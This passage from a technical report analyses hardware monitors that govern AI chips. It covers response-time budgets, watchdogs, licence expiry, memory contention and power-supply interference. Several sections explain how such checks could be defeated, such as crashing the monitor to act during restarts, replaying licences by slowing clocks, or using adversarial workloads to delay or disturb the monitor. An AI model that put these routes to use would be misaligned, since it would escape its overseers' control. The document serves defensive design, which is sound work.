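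| Case (times in milliseconds) | Observation | Evaluation | Signalling | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| One slow evaluation | 20 | 40 | 1 | 4 | 65 |
| Every evaluation slow | 40 | 40 | 1 | 4 | 85 |
| A bus access never returns | 20 | No limit | 1 | 4 | No limit |

A single slow evaluation still leaves 35 milliseconds to spare. If every evaluation is slow, a monitor that handles one reading at a time can't take the next reading until it has finished the last, so the observation interval also grows to 40 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds per evaluation, the total would be 105 milliseconds, which is too late.

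If a bus access never returns, the monitor can't finish its check, so an external watchdog has to act. But if the monitor reports to the watchdog after each check, no time limit can both avoid needless stops and ensure that every stop happens in time. One slow evaluation can leave 55 milliseconds between reports, so the limit has to be longer than that. If the monitor hangs just after a slow evaluation, though, the watchdog starts counting 40 milliseconds after the fault and the stop takes another 5, so the limit has to be shorter than 55 milliseconds.

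A better solution is to put a time limit on the bus access, as TI's timeout gaskets do. If the gasket cancels the access after 10 milliseconds and the monitor treats the missing reading as a fault, the response takes 20 + 10 + 1 + 4 = 35 milliseconds. The external watchdog is then needed only for other kinds of hang.

Every figure in such a budget should be a worst case. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* explains that engineers add up the maximum guaranteed times, and that a standard for safety networks allows measurements only as a plausibility check on this analysis. If the measured delay never exceeds 30 milliseconds, the tests may not have included the conditions that cause a longer one.

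*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes fixed worst-case figures as too pessimistic for driving software and average figures as unsafe. It proposes estimating the probability of each delay and matching it to the failure rate the safety goal permits. Since rare delays can still exceed the limit, the car also needs a fail-safe action, and it should detect that it will probably miss the limit early enough to start that action. In the example above, stopping takes 5 milliseconds, so the stop must begin within 95 milliseconds of the fault. A monitor that has been evaluating one reading for 75 milliseconds should stop the accelerator without waiting for the result, since the fault may already be 95 milliseconds old.

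This approach is reasonable for a large program that shares memory with many others. For a small monitor with private memory, a fixed worst case is easier to calculate and doesn't depend on estimates of how often delays occur.

The fault-tolerant time interval is also uncertain. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* notes that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred, but currently rely on subjective judgement for when the hazard began. Engineers can at least measure a car's speed and braking distance, whereas it is often unclear when a language model's output becomes dangerous.

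The monitor's response time determines how much a model can write before the monitor reacts. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about three in 30 milliseconds and ten in 100 milliseconds. Three tokens may be enough for an AI agent to finish a short command that deletes a file, though they would be harmless in an essay. The monitor can prevent this by checking each token before releasing it, which would delay the output by a fraction of a second.

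But the monitor often can't judge a single token without seeing others. If it needs 50 tokens to recognise a dangerous instruction, it has to wait half a second for them, and its 5-millisecond evaluation adds little to that delay. Millisecond response times are therefore most useful for physical faults and machine control, and for enforcing a decision that another system has already made.

### When the monitor fails

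When a watchdog finds that the monitor has stopped, the system can stop the model, let it run unsupervised for a while, or switch to a simpler fallback. The choice depends on whether stopping the model is safe and whether anyone could benefit from the gap in supervision.

Stopping is the usual choice if it can't hurt anyone. Infineon, a maker of car and industrial chips, calls a system fail-safe if it prevents harm by entering a safe state when any of its elements fails. For a chatbot, the safe state may be to produce no output.

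Guillotine applies this rule strictly. Its hypervisor cores and the administrators' console exchange heartbeats, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. Mickens and colleagues also require the hypervisor to reboot into this offline state if it fails one of its own software checks or gets an unexpected hardware error. Because going offline also switches off the model cores, the model never runs unsupervised. If the console has failed, the switches that disconnect the cables need to open without a command from it.

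The drawback is that a broken link to the console shuts down a healthy model until enough administrators agree to restart it. Also, as with other watchdog signals, a hypervisor may send heartbeats on time while failing to examine the model's requests.

Letting the model continue while the monitor restarts is more reasonable if only random faults matter. Suppose the inference compute has a dangerous fault once every 10,000 hours on average and the monitor takes one second to restart. If the two failures are independent, the chance of a dangerous fault during that second is about one in 36 million. But an attacker who can crash the monitor can act during that second, or crash the monitor repeatedly. The chip should therefore stop when its governance logic fails, or at least block its outputs until the monitor has restarted.

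A car on a motorway can't safely switch off its driving computer. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) lists handing control to the driver and stopping in a safe place as examples of a safe state. Reaching either takes time, so the car has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced functions. The guidelines on ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) devote a clause to systems like this, where losing a function is itself a hazard.

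*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a system with a normal channel and a fallback channel that has fewer functions and runs only for a limited time. The logic that selects a channel has to meet ASIL D, and every sequence of steps in the switch has to finish within the fault-tolerant time interval. This design moves much of the risk into the selection logic. If that logic fails, the car may keep following a faulty channel when a working one is available, so the logic also needs protection from whatever disabled the monitor.

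### The cost of false stops

A monitor that reads the accelerator every 20 milliseconds makes 4.32 million checks a day. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the monitor will stop a healthy chip about four times a day. Thousands of chips in a data centre may work on one training run, and a single stopped chip can hold up the others. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists infrequent false positives among its design goals.

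Requiring two failed checks in a row would greatly reduce false stops, to about one in 630 years for each chip if the errors were independent. In practice the improvement would be smaller, since a voltage dip or a busy memory bus can spoil several readings in a row. The response time would rise from 30 to 50 milliseconds because the monitor would have to wait for a second reading.

Commercial watchdogs use counters for the same purpose. One Texas Instruments design (2020) counts failed reports and has separate thresholds for a warning and a reset. *In Compliance Magazine* describes a watchdog with two outputs. The first resets a process or peripheral after about 100 milliseconds, and the second resets the whole system after about 500. The earlier reset may fix a jammed sensor link without restarting everything. Neither output would meet a 100-millisecond limit, because even the first takes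 about that long to start its reset.

Some false stops come from poor configuration. Thor's error pin doesn't start switching until shortly after the chip leaves reset, so NVIDIA tells developers to delay the start of monitoring. Otherwise the microcontroller treats a normal startup as a failure. Frequent false stops also give operators a reason to raise the thresholds or turn the monitor off.

### Trusted time for licences

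An expiring licence works like a very slow watchdog, since the chip stops if a renewal doesn't arrive. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an authority could renew a licence only after auditors have received evidence that the owner has followed the rules. If the authority discovers misuse just after renewing a three-day licence, the chip can keep working for three more days. A model that produces 100 tokens a second would write about 26 million tokens in that time, compared with three tokens in the 30 milliseconds the monitor takes to respond.

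The chip has to know the date to enforce a licence's expiry date. Ordinary computers use a real-time clock, which runs on a small battery when the power is off. An owner who controls the circuit board could set this clock back or remove its battery, and then reuse an expired licence. Reusing an old message in this way is called a replay attack.

The chip could instead ask a trusted server for the time. To prevent replay, each request and its signed reply should contain a new random number, as in Petrie's licences. This proves that the server wrote the reply after the request, but the owner could still hold the reply back for a week and leave the chip's clock a week behind. The chip therefore needs to reject slow replies, which requires a local clock that the owner can't slow down.

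Petrie's off-switch counts operations, so it doesn't need a date. If someone cuts the power, the owner loses only the unused allowance, whereas a chip that relies on a battery-powered clock could end up with the wrong date.

However, a count is a poor substitute for a deadline. If a security block performs a billion operations a second at full load, a three-day allowance is about 260 trillion operations. An owner who uses the chip at a tenth of its capacity can make this last 30 days, and a thief who keeps the chip powered but idle can save it for months. The count also can't enforce rules such as a daily limit on operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists accurate timekeeping as a design goal so that the guarantee processor can enforce rules that depend on time.

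| | Secure real-time clock | Count of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Rules it can enforce | Expiry dates, limits per day | A total amount of computation |
| Loss of power | Needs a protected battery or a new trusted time | Allowance returns to zero |
| Idle chip | Licence still expires | Allowance lasts until used |
| Main attack | Slow the clock or delay a time message | Do useful work that the counter misses |

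Licences can also work without random numbers. Petrie describes a block that keeps a permanent count of the licences it has used by writing to antifuses, tiny components that change state only once. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses. The count survives a power cut, but an attacker who disables the high-voltage source needed for writing might stop the count from advancing and reuse a licence.

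Another of Petrie's blocks uses no cryptography, and its security depends on how long it takes to guess a licence. After five years of monthly licences, an attacker would have seen up to half of the block's secret and would need about 33 million guesses to forge a new licence. With a one-second delay per guess, this would take about a year, or about six months if the attacker could double the speed of the clock that times the delay.

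Petrie suggests sending licences by satellite or carrying them to the data centre on storage devices, so that a network failure doesn't stop the chips unnecessarily. Losing every copy of the signing keys would be worse, because the chips would never run again, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places.

The chip could combine the two methods by counting both operations and the time since its last licence, and stopping when either reaches its limit. Both allowances would start at zero when the power comes on, so the chip wouldn't need a battery or the date. The timer would still need an accurate clock. If it used an on-die oscillator that ran 20% slow, a 72-hour licence would last 90 hours.

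## Contention for shared memory and interconnect

A monitor with its own core and clock can still be late if it has to read data from memory it shares with the inference compute. Its clock still runs at the right speed, but the core has to wait for the data.

A monitor might have to finish each check within 1 millisecond. If a check makes 2,000 reads from the shared DRAM, one after another, and each read takes 100 nanoseconds when nothing else is using the memory, the reads take 0.2 milliseconds. If traffic from the accelerator makes each read eight times slower, they take 1.6 milliseconds and the monitor misses its deadline, even though no part of the chip has failed. Even a fivefold slowdown would use the full millisecond and leave no time for the monitor's calculations. The 225-fold slowdown that Garofalo and colleagues measured on Carfield's host cores would stretch the same reads to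 45 milliseconds.

### Where the delays come from

When a shared cache is full, new data replaces old data, even if the old data belongs to another program. This is a particular problem for a monitor that runs only occasionally. If an accelerator reads weights at 100 gigabytes a second through a 4-megabyte cache, 2 gigabytes pass through the cache in 20 milliseconds, which is 500 times its capacity. A monitor that runs every 20 milliseconds will probably have to fetch its data from DRAM each time.

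These evictions also make the monitor's worst-case execution time harder to calculate. On a single core, engineers only have to consider the program's own memory accesses. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) explains that on a multicore chip they also have to count the data that programs on other cores may evict, ideally at every point in the program.

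Reads that miss the cache join a queue at the memory controller. Each DRAM bank stores data in rows and has to open a row before reading from it. *MemGuard* (Yun, Yao and colleagues, 2013) used older DDR2 memory, on which a read took 9 cycles if its row was already open and 19 if it wasn't. Controllers therefore reorder the queue so that requests for the same row go together. This increases total throughput, but it also lets later requests from the accelerator overtake a read from the monitor. Controllers also hold writes and send them in large batches, because switching the data bus between writing and reading takes time. A read that arrives during a batch may have to wait for the batch to finish.

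A chip's advertised memory speed says little about these delays. Banks can work in parallel, and the peak speed depends on many of them being busy at once. In the worst case every request needs a different row in one bank, so the memory delivers a single 64-byte block each time that bank changes rows. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, estimate that this takes 60 nanoseconds on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin AGX, which gives a guaranteed bandwidth of

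64 bytes / 60 nanoseconds = 1.07 gigabytes per second

The measured bandwidth was 1.04 gigabytes a second, about 0.5% of the board's peak of 204.8. Newer memory has a higher peak mainly because it has more banks. The time to change rows depends on the electrical properties of the memory cells and has stayed between about 45 and 65 nanoseconds over several generations.

Even light memory traffic can cause long delays. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Sullivan and colleagues slowed a test program by a factor of 88 with less than 440 megabytes a second of competing traffic, under 3% of the board's peak bandwidth. A monitor that only checks how much data the accelerator is moving could therefore miss the cause of its own delay.

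Requests also compete for the interconnect, where an arbiter selects which one goes next. Accelerators typically move data in long bursts, and a single read may wait for several of them. If four accelerators each have a 256-cycle burst ready and the arbiter serves requesters in turn, the monitor's read may wait 1,024 cycles, or about a microsecond at 1 GHz. Splitting the bursts into 16-cycle pieces reduces that wait to 64 cycles.

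*AXI-REALM* (2025) describes a circuit that splits bursts in this way and limits how much data each sender can move in a given period. The circuit reduced the delay in reaching the shared memory by a factor of up to 24 and added less than 2% to the area of a test chip design. The time-critical program still reached at most 68.2% of its undisturbed performance. Carfield also splits bursts, and it buffers each write until all the data has arrived, so that a sender cannot reserve the interconnect before its data is ready. This buffering adds at most one clock cycle.

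Alarms from the accelerator can also arrive late if the monitor shares an interrupt controller with the application cores, because they may have to wait behind network and disk events. Carfield's safe domain has its own interrupt controller and starts to respond within six clock cycles, compared with 12 and 20 on two commercial chips that Garofalo and colleagues list. If the code that handles the alarm is in shared DRAM, the core then has to fetch it through the same queues as everything else, and these figures don't include that delay.

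### Late but correct results on a Jetson board

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) measured how load affects a neural network on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small NVIDIA board whose CPU and GPU share one DRAM. Swami ran the image-recognition model MobileNetV2 on the GPU in one set of tests and on the CPU in another, with a limit of 100 milliseconds per image, as for a medical device that has to process ten images a second.

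Each test consisted of ten runs of 500 images. Some tests used a program that kept the CPU between 25% and 100% busy. A combined test used 75% CPU load, half-full memory, four Bluetooth connections and constant writing to disk. The GPU took about 10.6 milliseconds per image in all of them. The CPU was much slower under load:

| Load | Mean CPU time per image | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
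| CPU 25% busy | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU 50% busy | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
| CPU 75% busy | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU 100% busy | 70.9 ms | 117.0 ms |
| Combined | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of images were finished. Even at 25% load, where the mean was a third of the limit, about one image in a hundred took more than 111 milliseconds, which averages alone would not have shown.

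The load delayed the model's outputs but didn't make them wrong. The CPU outputs didn't change. On the GPU, small rounding differences appeared even without load, but no class probability moved by more than 0.025 in any test, half the threshold Swami had set for a meaningful change. Both versions would therefore have passed an accuracy check, including the one that was too slow.

The GPU and CPU versions differed in more than their hardware. The GPU version used 16-bit numbers and NVIDIA's TensorRT software, while the CPU version used 32-bit numbers and ONNX Runtime. The GPU times also included image preparation, but the CPU times didn't. Swami acknowledges that the difference in their results can't be attributed to separate hardware alone.

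It is also unclear how much of the delay came from memory, because the load programs took turns with the model on the CPU cores and the model was often waiting for processor time. The GPU memory test varied how full the DRAM was, which doesn't necessarily change how much bandwidth is in use. The steady GPU times are therefore only weak evidence that the GPU would withstand heavy competition for bandwidth.

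Swami delayed inference but didn't test a monitor. A monitor running as an ordinary program on the same CPU would probably be delayed similarly, and would then reach the right decision too late. A monitor on its own core wouldn't lose processor time to other programs, but contention for the shared cache and DRAM could still delay it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the inference delay came from that contention.

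### When the monitor shares the GPU

Some monitors are themselves neural networks, such as a classifier that screens a larger model's outputs, and may have to share a GPU with the model they monitor. Nesti and colleagues warn that GPUs speed up networks on average but make their response times highly variable, especially when several networks run at once.

NVIDIA offers three ways to share a GPU between programs. Multi-Process Service (MPS) is software that lets programs run side by side and reduces the overhead of switching between them, but it doesn't strictly reserve resources for any of them. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available on some data-centre GPUs, divides the hardware into partitions with separate compute units and memory resources. Green Contexts are a newer software feature that reserves compute units for each program but doesn't isolate memory, so the programs still compete for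 the same buses and DRAM.

Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared the three with six image-recognition networks. They first found the highest rate at which each network, running alone, could process images without missing a deadline. They then ran two copies of the network together. The first always worked at this maximum rate, while the second started at one image a second and gradually sped up. An image counted as a timeout if the first copy didn't finish it within the time its rate allowed.

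On an A100, a data-centre GPU, a medium-sized network had the most timeouts when the copies shared the GPU without MPS or MIG. MPS reduced the timeouts significantly, and MIG kept them close to zero. With larger networks, some timeouts appeared even under MIG once the second copy ran fast enough, so MIG's isolation isn't complete. The smallest networks had few timeouts under any arrangement, probably because they left much of the GPU idle.

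MIG's isolation can reduce throughput. With three of the A100's seven blocks of compute units, MobileNetV2's maximum rate fell from 147 images a second to 123, although the largest networks kept their full rate. Operators also can't resize the partitions while programs are using them, which makes MIG awkward if the monitor's workload varies.

The Jetson Orin Nano doesn't support MIG, so Martín and colleagues tested Green Contexts there, giving each copy four of the GPU's eight compute units. The first copy still had many timeouts. The board was close to its 20-watt power limit, and the GPU's clock sometimes dropped to about half its maximum speed. Reserving compute units doesn't help much against this, because a lower clock slows all of them.

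Martín and colleagues repeated the test on the Jetson Orin AGX, which has a higher power limit. They again gave each copy four compute units, and they fixed the GPU's clock at 1.02 GHz, the Nano's maximum. Timeouts fell drastically, to a level similar to MIG's on the A100. The researchers attribute the improvement to power, and the clock measurements support this. But the AGX also has more memory bandwidth than the Nano, so the result doesn't show that Green Contexts would protect a monitor from a model that used most of that bandwidth. A large language model might use that much, since it has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it generates text.

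Swami had run up to four other programs alongside a model on the GPU of a similar Orin Nano and found no effect on the model's speed. This is probably because the model needed the GPU for only about a tenth of the time, whereas Martín and colleagues ran theirs as fast as it would go. Isolation tests at light load are therefore weak evidence of how well isolation will work on a fully used chip.

### Private memory

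Private memory beside the monitor's core avoids most of these delays. Suppose a designer moves 1,900 of the 2,000 reads in the example to tightly coupled memory that responds in 5 nanoseconds. Those reads take 9.5 microseconds however busy the rest of the chip is. The other 100 take 80 microseconds at the eightfold slowdown, so the total is about 0.09 milliseconds instead of 1.6. Shared memory would have to slow down 99-fold before the monitor's reads alone used up the millisecond.

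On-chip memory takes up far more area per bit than DRAM, so a monitor that includes a neural network may not fit in it.

The reads that remain are often the most important, since they fetch the accelerator's current state. The chip could copy that state into the monitor's memory at regular intervals, with a firewall limiting the copies to one small region. The monitor would then never wait for a reading, but a busy interconnect could still make the copies late. Each copy would need a counter or time stamp so that the monitor could recognise an old reading and treat it as a fault.

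### Cache partitioning and MPAM

If the monitor has to use a shared cache, the chip can reserve part of it for the monitor. Software can also do this without special hardware through cache colouring, which places different programs' data at addresses that map to different parts of the cache. *H-MBR* (Oliveira, 2025) notes that modern hypervisors typically include cache colouring. Both methods leave less cache for the rest of the chip, which tends to increase its traffic to DRAM.

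Most car and phone chips use processor designs from Arm, which has defined a standard set of controls called MPAM (Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring). The Linux kernel documentation's *MPAM* explains that the CPU labels each memory request according to the group its program belongs to. Caches and memory controllers can then divide their space or bandwidth among the labels and measure how much each one uses. The operating system has to set the right label whenever it switches programs. If the safety monitor is designed not to rely on the operating system, a hypervisor or firmware therefore has to restrict which labels the operating system can use.

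Arm's *Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM) Software Guide* (2023) describes all of these controls as optional in every component, so a chip may support MPAM in its cache but not in its interconnect. The guide also says that physically separate servers are still the way to ensure enough resources for critical workloads.

Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *A First Practical Look at Arm's MPAM for Real-Time Systems*, tested MPAM on a commercial 12-core chip, the CIX CD8180. They ran a memory-heavy vision program on one core while seven others generated interfering traffic. Without partitioning, the program was up to 8 times slower than when it ran alone. Reserving ten-twelfths of the shared cache for it reduced the slowdown to 3 times. A similar improvement would cut the time for the 2,000 reads from 1.6 milliseconds to 0.6, within the deadline. However, the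 vision program was still slower than when it ran alone because it continued to compete for DRAM.

The bandwidth controls were less predictable. The chip offers one of MPAM's schemes, which gives each program a priority from 0 (highest) to 63. Turning it on substantially reduced the slowdown, but lowering the interfering cores' priority had almost no further effect. In another test, lowering a program's own priority nearly doubled its bandwidth, the opposite of what the specification suggests. Pradhan and colleagues couldn't explain this with certainty. They found no MPAM support in the interconnect, and without a public manual they couldn't tell whether the DRAM controller had any.

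The software for using MPAM is becoming easier to use. Pradhan and colleagues had to adapt Arm's test drivers because standard Linux had no interface for MPAM. *History log of /linux/drivers/resctrl/mpam_resctrl.c* shows that Linux developers have since added one. But better software doesn't help if the chip lacks the needed control or implements it in an unexpected way.

### Bandwidth budgets

A bandwidth budget limits how much each core can read and write in a given period. MemGuard enforces these budgets in the operating system. At the start of each 1-millisecond period, every core receives an allowance of memory accesses, which a hardware counter in the core tracks. When the allowance runs out, the counter triggers an interrupt, and the operating system stops running that core's programs until the next period. The allowances must add up to no more than the guaranteed bandwidth, which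 the memory can deliver even in the worst case.

Yun and colleagues tested MemGuard on a four-core Intel desktop processor. A memory-heavy program lost 53% of its performance when another core ran programs designed to overload the memory. When MemGuard reserved 1 gigabyte per second of memory bandwidth for the first program and 0.2 for the others, the first program ran as well as it did alone with the same reservation.

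The two reservations added up to 1.2 gigabytes a second, which was all the guaranteed bandwidth, but the memory's peak was 6.4 gigabytes a second. Strict budgets would therefore leave up to 81% of the peak unused. To recover some of this, MemGuard can predict which cores won't need their full budget and lend the rest to other cores. When a prediction is wrong, a core doesn't get its guaranteed bandwidth in that period. Yun and colleagues report an error rate below 5%, which is acceptable for playing video but not for a monitor with a hard deadline. Designers can turn off the lending for individual cores.

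A budget also doesn't control when in the period a core uses its allowance. At 0.2 gigabytes a second, a core can transfer 200,000 bytes per millisecond, or 3,125 blocks of 64 bytes. If the core requests them all at once and each takes 47.5 nanoseconds, the worst case on that computer, the requests occupy the memory for about 0.15 milliseconds. A monitor that had to respond within 0.1 milliseconds could therefore be late even if every core stayed within its budget.

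Shorter periods would reduce these bursts but cause more interrupts. *MemPol*, by Zuepke, Bastoni and colleagues, found that MemGuard with a 32-microsecond period could make a program up to 2.4 times slower. MemPol instead regulates memory use from another core. On a Zynq UltraScale+, one of the two small real-time cores reads the application cores' counters every 6.25 microseconds and uses the chip's debugging hardware to halt any core that has exceeded its budget. An application core then spends no time on these interrupts, but it can exceed its budget before the next reading.

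This arrangement suits a monitor better than MemGuard does, since an attacker who takes over the operating system can switch MemGuard off. A safety island could run the same kind of program and limit the traffic that delays it. But manufacturers usually disable access to the debugging hardware in finished products, because it can bypass the protections of the operating system or hypervisor. *ETM²* (Zuepke, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a tracing circuit inside each Arm core to count memory accesses and interrupt the core as soon as they reach its budget. This avoids the overshoot, but it depends on the same debugging hardware and needs an interrupt handler on the core it restrains. It also doesn't work on NVIDIA's Orin, where the necessary interrupt isn't available.

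These methods limit memory traffic from CPU cores, but on an AI chip most of the traffic may come from the accelerator. An accelerator can't run an interrupt handler as a core does, so the interconnect or memory system has to enforce the limit, as in *AXI-REALM* and Carfield. Oliveira's H-MBR sets budgets for whole virtual machines, which is convenient when the monitor and the model's software run in separate ones, but it also limits only traffic from CPU cores.

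Memory bandwidth limits strict enough for the worst case would also slow an accelerator severely. Sullivan and colleagues simulated a chip with four CPU cores and looked for the largest bandwidth budget that kept a critical program within about 10% of its normal speed. That budget allowed the other three cores only 53 megabytes a second between them. The researchers then applied the budget to each memory bank separately, since most of the delay arises when programs need the same bank. This gave almost the same protection, and ordinary programs ran 5.74 times faster on average than under a single overall budget. The extra circuits took up less than 0.5% of the chip's area and reduced its maximum clock speed by 3%.

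If the same budget applied to each of the 256 banks on a Jetson Orin AGX, the total would be only 13.6 gigabytes a second, about 7% of peak bandwidth. The right budget would differ on that board, but limits of this kind are clearly unsuitable for an accelerator that needs most of the bandwidth. For a small monitor, private memory is usually the less wasteful solution.

### Interference analysis in aviation

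Aircraft makers have to show regulators how much programs on a multicore processor can delay one another. CAST-32A, guidance that accompanies the aviation software standard DO-178C, requires them to demonstrate the "maximum credible interference" from shared caches, buses and memory controllers, according to *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026). AMC 20-193, the European aviation regulator's guidance on multicore processors, builds on CAST-32A. Developers who follow it identify the interference channels, which are the shared parts of the chip through which one program can affect another, and verify that their protection against each one works.

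Developers often estimate the interference by running the critical program alongside others that generate heavy traffic, but the true worst case may be longer than any delay they measure. They can instead calculate an upper limit from the chip's design. The 2026 paper does this for a model of one type of multicore chip and constructs a workload that reaches the limit, which shows that the limit is no higher than necessary. The result applies to a real chip only if the chip behaves as the model assumes, which engineers have to establish separately.

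With a proven limit on how much other traffic can slow memory reads, the designer can work out how much the monitor can do. If no traffic could make a 100-nanosecond read take more than eight times as long, the designer could plan for up to 1,250 reads per millisecond, or fewer if the monitor also needed time for calculations. The limit would hold even if the model's software were trying to delay the monitor.

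Both approaches require detailed knowledge of the chip, which buyers often can't get. Pradhan and colleagues had no public manual for the CD8180, and Sullivan and colleagues had to estimate the timing of the Orin AGX's memory because they couldn't find its specifications. Without such details, an engineer can't be sure of having found every interference channel, let alone calculate a limit for each. Regulators who want to rely on an on-chip monitor may need the chip maker to disclose them, at least in confidence.

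### Leaks and disturbed data

Contention can also leak information. When two programs share a cache or a memory queue, each one's speed depends partly on what the other is doing, so a model's software may be able to detect something about the monitor's activity. Private memory reduces both this risk and the risk from Rowhammer. Sullivan and colleagues mention a recent proposal to limit the traffic to each memory bank as a further defence against Rowhammer. However, preventing delays and preventing leaks can require different settings. Lending one core's unused bandwidth to others puts more of the bandwidth to use, but it also makes their speed depend on that core's activity. A monitor with secrets to protect should therefore keep a fixed bandwidth budget, even if much of it goes unused.

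## Shared power, heat and reset

Private memory protects a monitor from the model's memory traffic, but not from a drop in the supply voltage or an unexpected reset. Even a monitor with its own power domain usually shares some of the hardware that powers, cools and restarts the inference compute.

### From the regulator to the circuits

A voltage regulator on the circuit board converts an incoming supply, such as 3.3 or 12 volts, into the voltage the chip needs, often less than 1 volt. The current flows through copper layers in the board, the package and its solder connections, and into a grid of metal wires on the die. All of these have some resistance, which lowers the voltage, and some inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current. Capacitors along the way store charge near the circuits and supply it when demand rises faster than the regulator can respond.

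Chip makers use the term "power domain" for two different arrangements. In one, the monitor has its own regulator, power pins and on-die power grid. In the other, the monitor and the inference hardware share one supply, and large transistors can disconnect either side from it. These switches save power when one side is idle, but while both are on, a voltage dip in the shared supply reaches both.

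The safety island and main domain of TI's TDA4VM can have separate or shared supplies, depending on the board. Texas Instruments (2022) recommends a design with two power-management chips that lets the island act as an independent monitor of the main domain. In this design, the island's core has its own 0.85-volt regulator output on the first chip. The application cores use three other outputs of that chip, and the second chip supplies most of the main domain. The island's 3.3-volt pins have their own switch but draw on a shared supply. Both power chips also draw on one 3.3-volt input, so the island keeps running if a main-side regulator fails, but not if that input is lost.

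In another design for the same processor, one regulator output feeds both the island's core and the main domain's memory arrays, and there is no mode in which the island runs alone (Texas Instruments, 2022). For a related chip, Texas Instruments says that separating the supplies takes two extra rails, or four if the island's pins use both 1.8 and 3.3 volts. It also says that one of its power chips isolates or groups the two sides' supplies depending on the state of a single pin at power-up. A buyer therefore can't tell from the processor's data sheet whether a finished product has separate supplies.

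A data sheet's wording may also cover less than it seems to. For the AM62A, a chip for camera systems, Texas Instruments (2023) mentions an independent voltage domain for the safety domain's peripherals, which leaves open whether the safety domain's processor core has one too.

### Signals between power domains

When a domain loses power, its outputs no longer hold a valid 0 or 1, and the circuits that receive them may read them as random commands. An isolation cell prevents this by holding the signal at a fixed value while the sending side is off. The cell must draw power from the side that stays on. Normally, the power controller turns on isolation before cutting power. When it restores power, it resets the domain before releasing isolation.

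In a sudden failure, such as the accelerator's regulator tripping, the voltage may collapse before the isolation turns on, and the monitor may briefly read invalid values. A sensor on the accelerator's supply can shorten this period by turning on the isolation as soon as the voltage falls.

The designer also has to choose the fixed value. Suppose a wire carries a 1 when the accelerator has a fault. If the isolation cell holds it at 0, an accelerator that has lost power looks healthy. If the cell holds it at 1, the monitor gets an alarm whenever power management turns the accelerator off, so it needs another way to recognise a planned shutdown. On the wire that carries the monitor's stop command, the fixed value should mean "stop", so that the model can't run when the monitor has no power.

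Two powered domains may run at different voltages. A 1 from an accelerator at 0.6 volts may be too low for an island at 0.85 volts to read reliably. Level shifters convert signals between the two voltages. They work only within a certain voltage range, so a deep dip on one side can corrupt signals even when the other side has a stable supply.

### Voltage droop

When an accelerator starts a large operation, its current can rise much faster than the regulator can react, and the supply voltage droops. *Mitigating Compiler Fusion-Induced Power Bursts in Mobile NPU Inference* (2026) describes a resistive and an inductive part. The resistive part is the change in current multiplied by the resistance. For a step of 200 amperes through 0.2 milliohms, it is

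200 A × 0.0002 Ω = 0.04 V

or 40 millivolts, about 5% of a 0.75-volt supply. The inductive part depends on how fast the current rises. If the same step takes 100 nanoseconds and the path has an inductance of 10 picohenries, it adds

10 pH × 200 A / 100 ns = 20 mV

for as long as the current is rising. The total could then reach 60 millivolts, or 8%, though capacitors on the die would supply some of the current and reduce it.

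Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a signal can arrive after the clock tick that should have captured it. The flip-flop then stores the wrong bit. *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* (Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research on GPUs found such errors at droops of 5 to 12%. How much of the accelerator's droop reaches the monitor depends on where their power supplies separate.

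| Monitor's supply | What reaches it from the 200 A step |
|---|---|
| Same rail, with or without its own switch | Up to the full 40 mV, depending on how much of the path it shares |
| Own rail, from a regulator that shares the accelerator's input | A small dip at the input, most of which the monitor's regulator removes |
| Own regulator on a separate input | Nothing through the supply, but some noise through the shared ground |

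In the second case, the accelerator draws 200 amperes at 0.75 volts, or 150 watts. A lossless regulator would need about 45 amperes from a 3.3-volt input to supply this. That current would lower the input voltage by 9 millivolts, or 0.3%, if the shared input wiring had a resistance of 0.2 milliohms. The shared ground in the third case is harder to avoid because the two sides need a common reference to exchange signals. If the accelerator's 200 amperes return through 0.05 milliohms that the monitor also uses, the monitor's ground shifts by 10 millivolts.

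Repeated steps can cause larger droops than a single one. The inductance L and capacitance C of the power network give it a natural frequency,

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

and load changes near that frequency reinforce one another. Jiang and colleagues, from the University of Texas and AMD, simulated a power network for NVIDIA's A100 and found two such resonances, at 35 and 1.5 MHz. A 100-watt swing in power at 10 kHz, far from either, produced a droop of 45 to 80 millivolts. At 35 MHz, a swing of only 10 watts produced more than 105 millivolts within four cycles.

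Jiang and colleagues then simulated two language models, Gemma3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Matrix multiplications caused droops of 45 to 120 millivolts on a 1-volt supply, and test programs written to hit the resonance caused droops of up to about 250 millivolts. The exact figures are uncertain because the power-delivery network was an estimate based on other processors. However, they also report measurements from an industry GPU lab in which modern workloads caused droops of up to 28%. Since software determines the timing of the load, a monitor that shares the rail with an adversarial model has to withstand the worst droop, not the typical one.

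Droop can also make an accelerator return wrong answers without crashing. *ReVolt* (2026) simulated image recognition on chips that calculate inside their memory, and accuracy fell sharply once the droop passed a threshold.

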